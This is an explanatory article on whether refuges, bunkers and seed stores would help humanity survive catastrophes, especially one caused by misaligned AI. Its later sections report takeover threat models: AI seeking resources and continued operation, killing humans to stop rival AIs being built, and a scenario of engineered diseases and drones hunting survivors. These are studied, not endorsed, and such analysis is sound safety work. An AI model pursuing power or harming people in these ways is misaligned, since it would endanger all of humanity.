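# Refuges and recovery plans as protection against AI catastrophe

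## What are refuges and recovery measures?

A refuge is a place whose people would be especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery. Bunkers, remote islands and isolated communities can serve as refuges. Researchers have proposed building them since the 2000s, mainly with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes in mind. Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence now fear that it could cause a disaster on the same scale, which raises the question of whether a protected group of survivors would help in that case.

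How well a refuge protects people depends on the disaster. A sealed door and filtered air may be enough against an engineered disease, but may hardly matter against a hostile AI far more capable than people. Survivors would still have to rebuild, and might face the same technology again.

### Places, stores and archives

Definitions differ on whether a refuge has to be purpose-built. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses the word only for places designed to survive a catastrophe and aid recovery. The *Refuges* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, has a similar definition. A wider definition that includes any place that would serve these purposes is more useful, because much of today's protection is accidental. Beckstead also surveys places that were not designed as refuges, which he calls "unintentional refuges",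 at some length.

Governments have built the largest refuges. Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers with food for four and a half months, and by one count they could hold the whole population plus a million more people. During the Cold War, the United States spent billions of dollars on bunkers that would keep its government running after a nuclear attack. Congress had one under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia, until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Submarines would also work as refuges, although nobody planned them for that purpose. An American nuclear submarine typically carries more than a hundred people and can stay under water for over 90 days.

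The advocacy group Survival International counts more than 100 peoples as "largely uncontacted". Many of them have little resistance to common diseases, but they meet few carriers, and they know how to live without modern technology. Beckstead thinks it would be very hard for any catastrophe of the kind refuges address to kill all of them at once. Islands have the sea as a barrier. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson published a paper on which island nations to prioritise as refuges from extreme pandemics.

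A sealed shelter is meant to isolate people wherever it is built, by controlling the air inside. An EA Forum post of December 2024, *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as ~$10,000/person*, presents an inflatable version with two rooms and an airlock. It is meant to protect against mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise. The post's author, who had worked on shelters for more than two years, warns that parts of the post may be entirely wrong because so little research exists on what such an outbreak would do.

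A refuge is meant to keep people alive and to help rebuild civilization afterward. Beckstead describes building one as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then have some advantage that lets them help civilization recover when people outside could not manage alone. If any part of the bet fails, so does the special case for building the refuge. A Swiss bunker looks well suited to surviving fallout, but nobody chose its occupants or supplies with rebuilding in mind.

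A recovery measure is anything people prepare in advance to help survivors rebuild. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) mentions agricultural seeds, tools and libraries. The best-known seed store is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened inside an Arctic mountain in 2008. An archive of manuals on smelting iron or making fertiliser would preserve knowledge in the same way. Seeds and manuals don't keep anyone alive during the disaster, so they help only if some people survive by other means.

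Refuges and recovery measures are survival-only measures, meaning they raise the chance that humanity survives but do not aim to make the surviving future better. Asteroid deflection systems are too. Research on getting AI systems to share human values, by contrast, could affect both whether people survive and what kind of world they live in afterwards. Saving humanity is worth more if humanity does something good with its future, so the case for a survival-only measure depends partly on how good that future is expected to be.

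### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The most discussed fear concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Engineers train a modern AI system on huge amounts of data and then examine the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that such systems are "grown rather than crafted" and already do things nobody asked for. An AI is misaligned when the goals it pursues conflict with human interests. A misaligned superintelligence would also be far more capable than people at nearly every task. An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining control over the world's future against human wishes.

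In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an AI system might seek resources, continued operation and freedom of action without malice, because these can be useful for many other goals and so improve its chances of finishing a task. Their argument is conditional and does not imply that every capable AI would seek power. Many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

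AI could also help cause a catastrophe without having harmful goals. A terrorist might use it to design a pathogen, or competing companies might give it control of power grids and payment systems before it was reliable enough. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate routes to disaster alongside misalignment, and note that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its user intended.

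A misaligned superintelligence might search for survivors, unlike a virus or a blackout, and this makes a large difference to people in a refuge. This is why Beckstead put runaway AI among the disasters that refuges would do little against.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Writers on AI often use "catastrophe" or "doom" for several outcomes that a refuge would affect quite differently. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

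Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A collapse is the loss of most of the population, or of industrial society worldwide, with some people still alive. It is unrecovered if humanity never regains an industrial civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki instead call a collapse irreversible when humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future for civilization. For them, a recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies, so a stable farming society that never industrialized again might count as a recovery, though it would not under the industrial definition.

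Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, possibly even prosperous, but without any real influence over the future and with no way of getting it back.

A refuge is meant mainly to prevent extinction. If its people can rebuild, it also guards against an unrecovered collapse. Seed stores and archives serve almost entirely this second purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path to an existential outcome as a chain in which an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and preservation or recovery fails. Refuges and recovery measures act mostly on the last link and do nothing to stop the hazard from arising or spreading.

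Disempowerment can also happen gradually, without a step that a refuge could interrupt. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing more and more consequential decisions to AI systems until they have lost both their influence and the means of restoring it. This requires no plague or explosion, and there may be no particular day on which anyone would think of entering a refuge. A refuge might not achieve much in a violent takeover either. If the AI systems in control let the survivors live, the refuge would have prevented extinction but left its people disempowered.

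The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that refuges would often make the difference between survival and extinction. People live in many places and in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. A refuge prevents extinction only if everyone outside it would die and the people inside would survive.

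### The early proposals

The economist Robin Hanson set out the basic argument for refuges in a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He reasoned that people will differ in their ability to hold out in some disasters, and that there might be a substantial chance that the number of survivors is close to the minimum needed to preserve humanity. A small group could then determine whether humanity survives. He proposed refuges with enough resources to sustain such a group through the disruption, the social collapse after it and the transition to a new society.

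In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny cited Hanson's claim that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances across a range of catastrophes. He supported it with genetic studies finding that the Americas and Polynesia were each settled by fewer than 100 founders. A hundred people would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, which Matheny considered a small setback compared with extinction. He knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied.

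The founder figures show that a very small group can grow into a large population. They are weaker evidence that people leaving a bunker could do the same, because the first Americans and Polynesians arrived in healthy environments and had generations of practice at living off the land.

In 2014, the philosopher Karim Jebari made a similar proposal based on engineering practice. Engineers often cannot list every way a system might fail, so they add barriers that contain damage whatever its cause, such as the bulkheads that keep a holed ship afloat. Jebari suggested isolated, self-sufficient and continuously staffed underground refuges as a barrier against extinction from unforeseen causes. In 2015, Baum and colleagues went further and treated independence from the Earth's surface as the ideal, which favors refuges deep underground, underwater or in space.

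Refuges appealed to these writers because so many people might live in the future. Beckstead grants that they would have an unimpressive cost per life saved, but says they could look exceptionally cheap when measured by the cost per future generation allowed to exist.

Some people then tried to act on the idea. EA Forum lists the June 2022 launch of a project for shelters against bioweapons and a "SHELTER Weekend" that August. Foundations linked to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there in case an event killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) traces the story to bankruptcy filings from 2023 and reports that nobody carried out the plan.

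### Bunkers in the AI industry

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He was preparing for a super-contagious virus, nuclear war or an AI "that attacks us". A 2026 feature film about OpenAI shows him in what looks like a doomsday shelter, but NDTV's *Artificial Shows Sam Altman With Guns. What Are Tech Bros Hiding?* says there is no credible public evidence that he owns an underground bunker.

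In 2023, people still rarely bought shelters because of AI. Ron Hubbard, whose Texas company Atlas Survival Shelters sells bunkers to wealthy clients, said in The Atlantic's *It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper* (2023) that he did not think a single customer had mentioned AI. His customers worried about nuclear weapons, meteors and the Yellowstone volcano.

That same summer, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly began a sentence at a meeting of its researchers with "Once we all get into the bunker". According to Futurism's *Hunker Down*, a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, and Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do. He added that going into the bunker would be optional.

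The account of Sutskever's bunker plan comes from people who were present, as reported in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) includes his reasoning, which many retellings leave out. He thought AGI would be so powerful that governments everywhere would want it, and the scientists would need protection. According to this account, the bunker was a defence against other people, so the plan is little evidence of whether Sutskever thought anyone could hide from a misaligned AI. OpenAI and Sutskever did not reply to Hetzner and Ivanova's questions, and no report shows that OpenAI built the bunker.

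By 2025 some AI researchers were preparing for pathogens that an AI had created or helped to create, a danger that a shelter might keep out. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Business Insider* article by Rob Price, describes the home shelter planned by a researcher whom Price interviewed and called Henry. Henry worked at a small AI safety lab in the San Francisco Bay Area and put the chance that AI would threaten all of humanity within a few years at about 50%. He planned to buy a plant-growing tent, stack several high-grade filters in front of the air intake, and keep the pressure inside higher than outside so that air would leak only outward. The rest of the space would hold food and water. He expected to spend less than $10,000, including food for three years, and later turned to buying land in California for something more permanent.

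Companies now sell similar protection ready-made. Ulrik Horn, who expects AI to make mirror organisms possible within five to ten years, founded Fønix to sell shelters at $39,000 each, with the first deliveries due in 2026. James Norris has built a "survival sanctuary" at an undisclosed site in Southeast Asia and helps clients set up their own. Both men earn money from the fear they describe, as Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* emphasizes. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave Price a different explanation for the mood in Silicon Valley. Like-minded people there live and work together and read the same forums, he said, and once they are deep in an extreme view of AI, they struggle to leave it.

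Judged as refuges, most of these private shelters are thin. A tent with three years of food might well carry a family through an outbreak. It has no wider community and no plan for rebuilding anything, so it meets the survival half of the definition and largely ignores the recovery half. (Whether a private way out also makes its owner more willing to take risks with everyone else's safety is another matter.)

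AI is also only one of several motives for the much bigger projects of the very rich. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet on his Hawaiian estate. He calls it a "little shelter", according to Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (2025). Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026) lists war, climate disasters and popular anger at concentrated wealth alongside AI as reasons for the demand for shelters.

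People voiced fears of AI itself more openly in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build technology that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction over the next ten years above 10%, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. Such figures are personal judgements, with no record of past cases to check them against.

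Reports of new escape plans followed within weeks. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*, says some early Anthropic employees were considering land in remote parts of the United States as a retreat if AI went wrong. The Korea Daily's version has a headline about tech workers buying bunkers, but the article describes employees who were still looking for property.

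## In which catastrophes does a refuge change the outcome?

The people who bought tents, bunkers and land in 2025 and 2026 were preparing for different disasters. A shelter that would save its owner in one disaster may be useless in another, or unnecessary because most people would survive anyway. Beckstead described a refuge as a bet with three parts, and he used that description to test in which of the catastrophes proposed by other researchers the bet could succeed.

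### Putting numbers on the bet

Every part of the bet has to come true, so the chance that a refuge changes the outcome is a product:

*chance of the catastrophe × chance that the refuge's people survive it × chance that nobody else could recover*

Each probability assumes that the events before it have happened. Beckstead gave no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the refuge has a 50% chance of surviving it, and everyone else has a 2% chance of failing to recover. The chance that the refuge makes the difference is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

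A flawless refuge, whose people always survived, would raise this only from 0.01% to 0.02%. If nobody outside could ever recover, it would be 0.5%, fifty times higher than the original. The chance of the catastrophe affects the result just as much, but the builders of a refuge can't change it, and anyone who could would want to lower it. The chance that nobody else could recover can therefore vary the most. It is practically zero for a hurricane, and it would be 100% for a plague that killed everyone outside.

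The numbers are also linked. A disaster violent enough to finish off everyone outside will often reach the people inside as well, while one that a refuge rides out easily will usually leave many other survivors. (The sum also takes for granted that the refuge's people do rebuild when it is up to them. If they managed it only half the time, 0.01% would become 0.005%.)

Beckstead asked whether a refuge would matter if a given catastrophe happened. He did not estimate how likely each one was. He considered catastrophes one at a time, so his analysis does not cover a plague followed by an asteroid strike, and he left out slow changes such as the rise of a totalitarian state.

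### Disasters that leave a refuge no role

Some disasters, which Beckstead calls "overkill", would kill the people in the refuge too. One example is "grey goo", an imagined swarm of nanorobots that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. He puts runaway AI, which could probably destroy any survivors, in the same group.

"Underkill" disasters do too little damage for anyone to need a refuge. Hanson had listed earthquakes and hurricanes among the possible global catastrophes, assuming that ever larger ones are possible, only rarer. Beckstead replied that physics limits their size. Rock breaks before an earthquake can get much beyond magnitude 9.6, and the 1960 Chilean earthquake, which was about that size, was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

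A third group of disasters would damage the environment for so long that waiting underground would not help. Beckstead's examples are climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from space. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, reports that a supernova or gamma-ray burst could badly deplete the ozone layer, and that such events happen near the Earth once every 250 to 500 million years. People in a refuge might survive the event itself, but they would run out of supplies and have to leave before the environment recovered.

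### When only the refuge survives

The case for a refuge is strongest in a sole-survivor catastrophe, in which only the people in refuges live through the period of destruction. Hanson, Matheny and Jebari all discussed the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist over many generations. That number matters mainly if the people in the refuge are the only ones left.

Few disasters would leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors. Even nuclear war would not, at least through its immediate effects. Beckstead cites a 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which estimated that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days. Tens of millions of people would still be alive in the two countries. He also could not see how a conventional war would cause rapid extinction, since the two sides would be unlikely to wipe out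 all remaining people, or each other's food supply, at the same time. The only other scenarios he knew of that might leave no survivors outside a refuge were a cobalt bomb and a pandemic engineered to kill everyone.

Leó Szilárd described the cobalt bomb in 1950. Its casing would be made of ordinary cobalt-59, which captures neutrons from the explosion and turns into radioactive cobalt-60. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so it decays far more slowly than most fallout. If enough of it spread over the planet, it might kill everyone on the surface, and people deep underground with an unusually large food supply might be the only survivors. Existing shelters would not be enough, because they generally hold at most about a year of food, and 88% of the cobalt-60 would remain after a year. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, put the period of lethal radiation at about 60 years, by which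 time more than 99.9% of the cobalt-60 would have decayed.

Beckstead doubts this scenario for two reasons. There is no public evidence that any country has built a cobalt bomb, and a British experiment with a radioactive tracer failed. Spreading the material is also very hard. A 1950 analysis found it uncertain that the cobalt would capture the neutrons as intended, and unlikely that the fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everybody. Later unpublished work by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion.

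Beckstead doubts that a pandemic would kill everyone, because it would have to reach even isolated peoples who meet few carriers. He does not call this impossible, since someone bent on killing all of humanity could spray a pathogen from aircraft over isolated peoples, or design one that travels through animals or the environment. Vaniver's *Biodefense Shelters* explains the difficulty by comparing a disease with an opponent that thinks. If one island closes its ports before the infection arrives, humanity survives, but a hostile artificial general intelligence could plan around the closed ports. Vaniver took part in the 2022 workshop on shelters and came away thinking that they had turned out to be of low value.

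In 2024 a group of biologists described something closer to Beckstead's environmental pathogen. They called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which they thought likely to evade natural predators as well as immune systems. Such an organism might reach an isolated village without a human visitor, which makes the sole-survivor case less far-fetched than it looked in 2015. But it might also stay in the environment after the killing stopped, and the people in a refuge would then face the problem of lasting damage instead.

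ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in his review that he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause extinction. For engineered agents, he cites one pair of researchers who called the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. These estimates are so far apart that any figure for the chance of the catastrophe is close to a guess.

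### Famine and social collapse

Many people would initially survive the disasters in Beckstead's remaining two groups. An asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with dust or smoke, dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. A refuge with a large store of food seems like an obvious solution.

Beckstead thinks that such a famine would probably not cause extinction. Humans survived the Toba supervolcano eruption about 74,000 years ago. Researchers once thought that Toba had nearly wiped them out, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes this unlikely. He also describes a dispute about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. One team of modellers estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave more than 2 billion alive. Another team expects much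 less soot and milder effects.

The world would also still have grain stores, livestock, fisheries, wild animals and the food in shops and kitchens, so the food in a refuge would add a negligible amount. But a refuge could change who gets to eat. Suppose the world had enough food for everyone for six months and the harvests failed for five years. Equal shares would leave everybody starving within the year, but the same food could feed one person in ten for the whole period. Fighting might destroy the stores, or people might share them out of fairness until they were gone. A secret, isolated refuge could protect its own supply from both. Beckstead finds this conceivable and perhaps plausible, but an armed gang that seized a grain elevator and refused to share could get the same result.

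In a social collapse the problem is a shortage of organisation. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive such a collapse, which today means over 800,000 people. Most of the world's houses, farms and mines would remain, though many power plants and factories would stop working. Hanson had suggested populating a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, equipped with the tools they use. Beckstead answered that plenty of farmers, hunters and survivalists would survive outside it.

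His one encouraging finding is that he thinks refuges could add isolation and coordination that the world would otherwise lack. A refuge would hold only a tiny share of the surviving people, food and skills, but it would have them together in one place, under one plan. Its people would avoid the trouble that scattered survivors of a terrible pandemic might have in finding and trusting one another. He considers both isolation and coordination worth more study, though he remains "somewhat doubtful" that refuges would play a crucial role in recovering from a famine or a collapse.

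Turchin and Green argue in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that coordination could be scarce after a collapse because looting the remains of the old civilization would be easier than making anything new. Survivors might get better at scavenging and forget how to produce. They compare this with the years after the Soviet Union fell, when selling a factory for scrap could be cheaper than restarting it. A community that kept its schools and its order could get ahead of the others. They also report a related point Jebari made at a 2017 workshop, that refuges would matter as places to consolidate even if many people survived elsewhere. The places they have in mind include New Zealand, Iceland and Japan, which have universities and populations from hundreds of thousands upwards. A bunker with a hundred people could hardly do the same, so the argument favors helping whole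 islands to keep functioning.

### The people who would survive anyway

A new refuge adds less if other people are already as well protected as its occupants would be. Today's submarine crews, bunkers and isolated peoples all raise the chance that someone else could recover. Beckstead's survey also includes private shelters. By 2010 the American company Radius Engineering had built 1,100 of them, and it estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access. Another company, Vivos, said in 2012 that it had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places.

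Some of these groups would be better at surviving than at starting again. Turchin and Green guessed in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any moment, with several thousand people aboard. Very few of the crew were women at the time, so the crews could not have founded a lasting population by themselves. The American government's Mount Weather bunker began as an all-male facility. Officials might also fail to reach such a bunker in the minutes between a missile warning and the explosion.

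The more such groups there are, the less a refuge adds. Suppose there were ten, each with a one-in-three chance of surviving and recovering unaided. If their fates were independent, the chance that all ten failed would be (2/3)^10, or about 2%, the figure in the example above. With only five groups it would be 13%, and a refuge would be worth more than seven times as much. In reality their fates would not be independent, because one catastrophe would strike all of them and whatever killed some would probably threaten the rest. The true chance that all of them failed would therefore be higher.

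This makes the fate of the isolated peoples relevant. Survival International now counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries, against the 100 or so in Beckstead's paper, although a fuller count does not mean there are more of them. Roads, miners and drug traffickers are closing in on many, according to AP's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025). Survival International's report warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. According to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group for the protection of these peoples, would not endorse that forecast for lack of information, but he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point. These peoples' claim to protection does not depend on their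 use to others, but their disappearance would also remove the survivors on whom Beckstead's argument most often relies.

How much these groups reduce the value of a refuge also depends on what counts as recovery. A few hundred hunter-gatherers would be enough if humans only need to continue to exist, but might not be if recovery means regaining an industrial civilization. Beckstead discusses the historian Joel Mokyr's view that modern technology grew out of a particular set of European practices in science and industry, and might never have appeared anywhere without them. On that view, the occupants of a well-stocked refuge could be the only survivors able to rebuild, even if others were alive elsewhere. Beckstead thinks this may be the most plausible way for a refuge to matter after a period of intense destruction, though he adds that even a refuge full of people with the right culture would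 not be guaranteed to succeed.

### A wider range of useful cases?

Baum and colleagues, writing in the same journal volume as Beckstead, were more hopeful than he was, arguing that isolated refuges could keep some people alive in many catastrophes. Turchin and Green propose turning nuclear submarines into refuges and dispute Beckstead's short list. They argue that new technology will make pandemics and radioactive contamination much more likely within 20 years than he supposed.

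They have a point about pandemics. They imagine an attacker releasing many different pathogens at once, which would defeat any single vaccine or natural resistance. That would make the attack deadlier but no more likely to reach remote places, so it addresses only part of Beckstead's doubt. Mirror bacteria, which neither paper discusses, are more directly relevant to whether a pandemic would reach those places.

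They cite a Russian project for a 20-megaton nuclear torpedo called Status-6, which they describe as a cobalt bomb. If they are right, a country may well build such a weapon, and Beckstead's remark that none exists carries less weight. But a torpedo would contaminate a coast, and the main technical objection was the difficulty of covering the whole planet evenly.

Their other additions include a gamma-ray burst, which a submarine could shelter from by moving to the far side of the Earth, and temporary heat of 50 to 70°C, which it could wait out in deep water. They also imagine a computer virus that turns cars, household robots and military drones against people. The machines would stop once they ran out of energy and factories stopped making more, and a submarine in a remote part of the ocean could outlast them.

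A submarine's crew might well survive each of these disasters, but Turchin and Green's own paper on islands gives reasons to think that other people would too. Islands on the sheltered side of the Earth would escape the worst direct radiation of a gamma-ray burst. High ground in the Himalayas or on polar islands might stay habitable with average temperatures around 60°C. Families on a tropical island with no robots could wait out the machine revolt until the batteries died. A refuge could survive most of the disasters on the longer list, but only some of those would leave nobody else to carry on.

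Turchin and Green also make a more general argument, based on asteroids. Beckstead thought there was little room between disasters that people survive without refuges and disasters that kill everyone even with them. They reply that the worst disasters are also the rarest. Asteroids about 10 km across hit the Earth roughly 30 times less often than those of 1 km, and 100 km asteroids are another 30 times rarer. If a submarine helps only at the 10 km size, then people would survive about 97% of these impacts without it, it could save humanity in 3%, and 0.1% would kill everyone anyway. They call the comparison imperfect.

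The split is evidence against Beckstead's overkill objection, since people in a refuge would survive about 30 of every 31 impacts bad enough to need one. But it supports his underkill objection, since nearly all impacts would be too mild to need a refuge. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid larger than 1 km in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The chance of one in which a refuge would make the difference is about 3 per cent of that, or 1 in 4 million. Some scholars think people would survive even a 10 km asteroid without special refuges.

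The pattern should hold best for natural disasters, in which small events outnumber large ones. The designer of an engineered pandemic may be trying to make it as deadly as possible, so there is no reason to expect its severity to follow the statistics of natural disasters. Turchin and Green accept that some catastrophes don't fit the pattern, and class a malicious superintelligence as overkill in every case.

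They put the chance that submarine refuges would secure human survival at only 1% to 10%, depending on the event, and they expect that in the most plausible catastrophes more people would survive on land than in submarines. Using that range instead of the 50% in the worked example lowers the result from 0.01% to between 0.0002% and 0.002%. They still consider even a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival worth having, partly because nobody knows well how large the largest risks are.

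### Disasters that nobody has foreseen

Jebari argues for refuges as protection against what he calls "black swan extinction events", catastrophes that nobody has predicted and to which nobody can assign a probability. His case therefore doesn't depend on any list of catastrophes. He borrows the engineering practice of using several barriers, each strong enough to prevent disaster by itself and different enough from the others that one cause is unlikely to break them all. Beckstead responded to him in a later paper.

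He wants people living inside his underground refuge at all times because a microbe could spread unnoticed for weeks before anyone fell ill, and people who ran to a shelter at the first news would carry it in with them. A crew already inside would not depend on anyone recognising the danger in time. Most existing bunkers lack this protection, as do private shelters whose owners plan to move in after a warning.

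Beckstead concedes that he can't prove such a refuge useless against unknown catastrophes, but argues that they will probably fall into the same groups as the known ones: too strong for a refuge to help, too weak to require one, or harmful mainly through famine and collapse. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on a list of little more than a dozen kinds of catastrophe that people had thought of by 2014. Mirror bacteria, which came to wide attention ten years later, fit the sole-survivor case better than most of what was on his list. They were not entirely unforeseen, since Beckstead had anticipated the general idea of a pathogen that spreads through the environment.

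Jebari also concedes that the number of human beings, and their spread over most of the Earth's land, already provide a safety margin, and he cites work finding that few plausible catastrophes would kill everyone. He adds that no one can know in advance which kind of human diversity will matter. By that reasoning, a fishing village on a remote island is also a barrier, and keeping it populated costs nothing.

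## Could people in a refuge outlast a misaligned superintelligence?

Beckstead disagreed with Turchin and Green about many disasters, but they all classed a hostile superintelligence as overkill, meaning that no refuge could survive it. Whether they are right depends on what the AI is trying to achieve and what it needs to keep running.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that its writers call their best guess about the coming years, has two endings, and in one of them the people in refuges die last. An AI system spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle, it kills most of them with engineered diseases. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes this passage in *My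 response to AI 2027* (2025).

Buterin thinks the diseases are far from certain to work. Only one side in the scenario has the powers of advanced AI, and he asks what would happen if the defenders had them too. That is a reason to doubt that the AI would win, but if it did win, the people in the bunker would be no better hidden.

### Why hiding would probably fail

The argument against refuges holds only if the AI can find the people inside, has a reason to kill them or to use up the air, warmth or land they depend on, and is still there when they would otherwise come out.

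Finding a refuge looks like the easiest part of a misaligned superintelligence's task. A bunker has builders, suppliers and a source of power, and A. Nobody, the pseudonymous writer of an EA Forum essay on billionaires' bunkers, argues that if any record of the site exists, the AI will have it. People also give off about 100 watts of heat each, so a refuge of a hundred people has to get rid of ten kilowatts, plus the heat from its equipment. Human observers are already fairly good at this kind of search. The 196 uncontacted groups on Survival International's list live in some of the least accessible places on Earth, and outsiders have still counted them. A. Nobody goes too far in treating discovery as absolutely certain, since even a very intelligent system would have to search a large planet with a limited number of sensors, though it wouldn't have to succeed quickly.

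In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares explains why an AI indifferent to humanity might kill everyone. One of his reasons applies directly to a small band of survivors: people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on the essay disputes how hard watching them would be, estimating that even several superintelligent AI guards per human would use few resources compared with feeding the humans.

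A. Nobody takes this worry to its extreme, claiming that an AI would remove even a minute risk from a single survivor. That doesn't follow, because removing a risk takes resources, though a system that already controlled the planet might need very few.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes an argument, made by participants in a forecasting tournament, that an AI might leave remote populations alone because they posed no threat, at least as long as they did not start to rebuild civilization. This argument applies less well to a refuge than to a fishing village, because a refuge is meant for rebuilding. Its tools, archives and trained staff would make it look more dangerous than the same number of hunter-gatherers, and its people would have trouble carrying out their purpose while staying harmless.

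The strongest argument against hiding is that the AI could persist indefinitely. A plague ends when it runs out of hosts. The dust from an asteroid impact settles within years, and even the cobalt-60 from the bomb that Jebari considered would decay to a survivable level in about 60 years. People preparing for those disasters know roughly how long they have to last. A superintelligence in control of the world could repair and replace its own machines, so it might never be safe to leave the refuge.

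### How the odds shrink with time

Suppose an AI has the same chance, *p*, of finding a refuge each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that the refuge is still hidden after *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*. The yearly chances below are invented, because nobody has data to estimate them from.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 10 years | Still hidden after 100 years | Still hidden after 1,000 years |
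|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the AI had a 5% chance of finding a refuge each year, it would find half of such refuges within 14 years and almost all within a century. At 1% a year, almost none would last a thousand years, but more than a third would last a century, which is longer than any of the other disasters Beckstead thought a refuge might wait out.

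Building more refuges helps less than one might expect. If the AI has a 5% chance of finding each refuge in any given year, the probability that at least one of a hundred is still hidden is about 45% after a century and 0.35% after two. Even these figures assume that the AI finds each refuge independently, but a method that revealed one would probably reveal many.

The yearly chance of a refuge being found might also change. If it started at 1% and doubled every ten years as the AI's sensors and factories spread, only about 4% of refuges would last 50 years, against 61% if it stayed the same. It could instead fall almost to zero if the AI stopped looking. The people inside might then live out their lives in peace, but mostly because the AI had lost interest rather than because they were well hidden.

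### An AI that seeks extinction

If an AI's goal is to kill every human, a good refuge might protect its people for years or decades. It could save them for good only if something else stopped the AI in the meantime.

An AI that actively wants to kill people seems less likely than films suggest. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative, estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 4% chance of such a desire leading to human extinction. He thinks the desire could come from training, where humans are so prominent that an AI might develop odd preferences about them.

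In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin worries more about irrationality. When today's systems defy people, he writes, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or self-consciously malicious persona. A far more capable system with the same flaw might try to kill everyone even if doing so badly hurt its own interests. If he is right, such a system might hunt down people in a refuge even though this would waste resources.

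The unusually hopeful essay *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* argues that an AI would see humans as a threat only for the first few seconds of its existence, until it had copied itself widely and stopped anyone from developing a competitor. It advises people to welcome their new ruler after that and adapt. A reader objected that being harmless would not keep people safe, since people kill plenty of harmless ants. The reader said humans would have to be valuable, or killing them would have to take more resources than they use. Even if the essay is right, people would survive because the AI had stopped trying to kill them.

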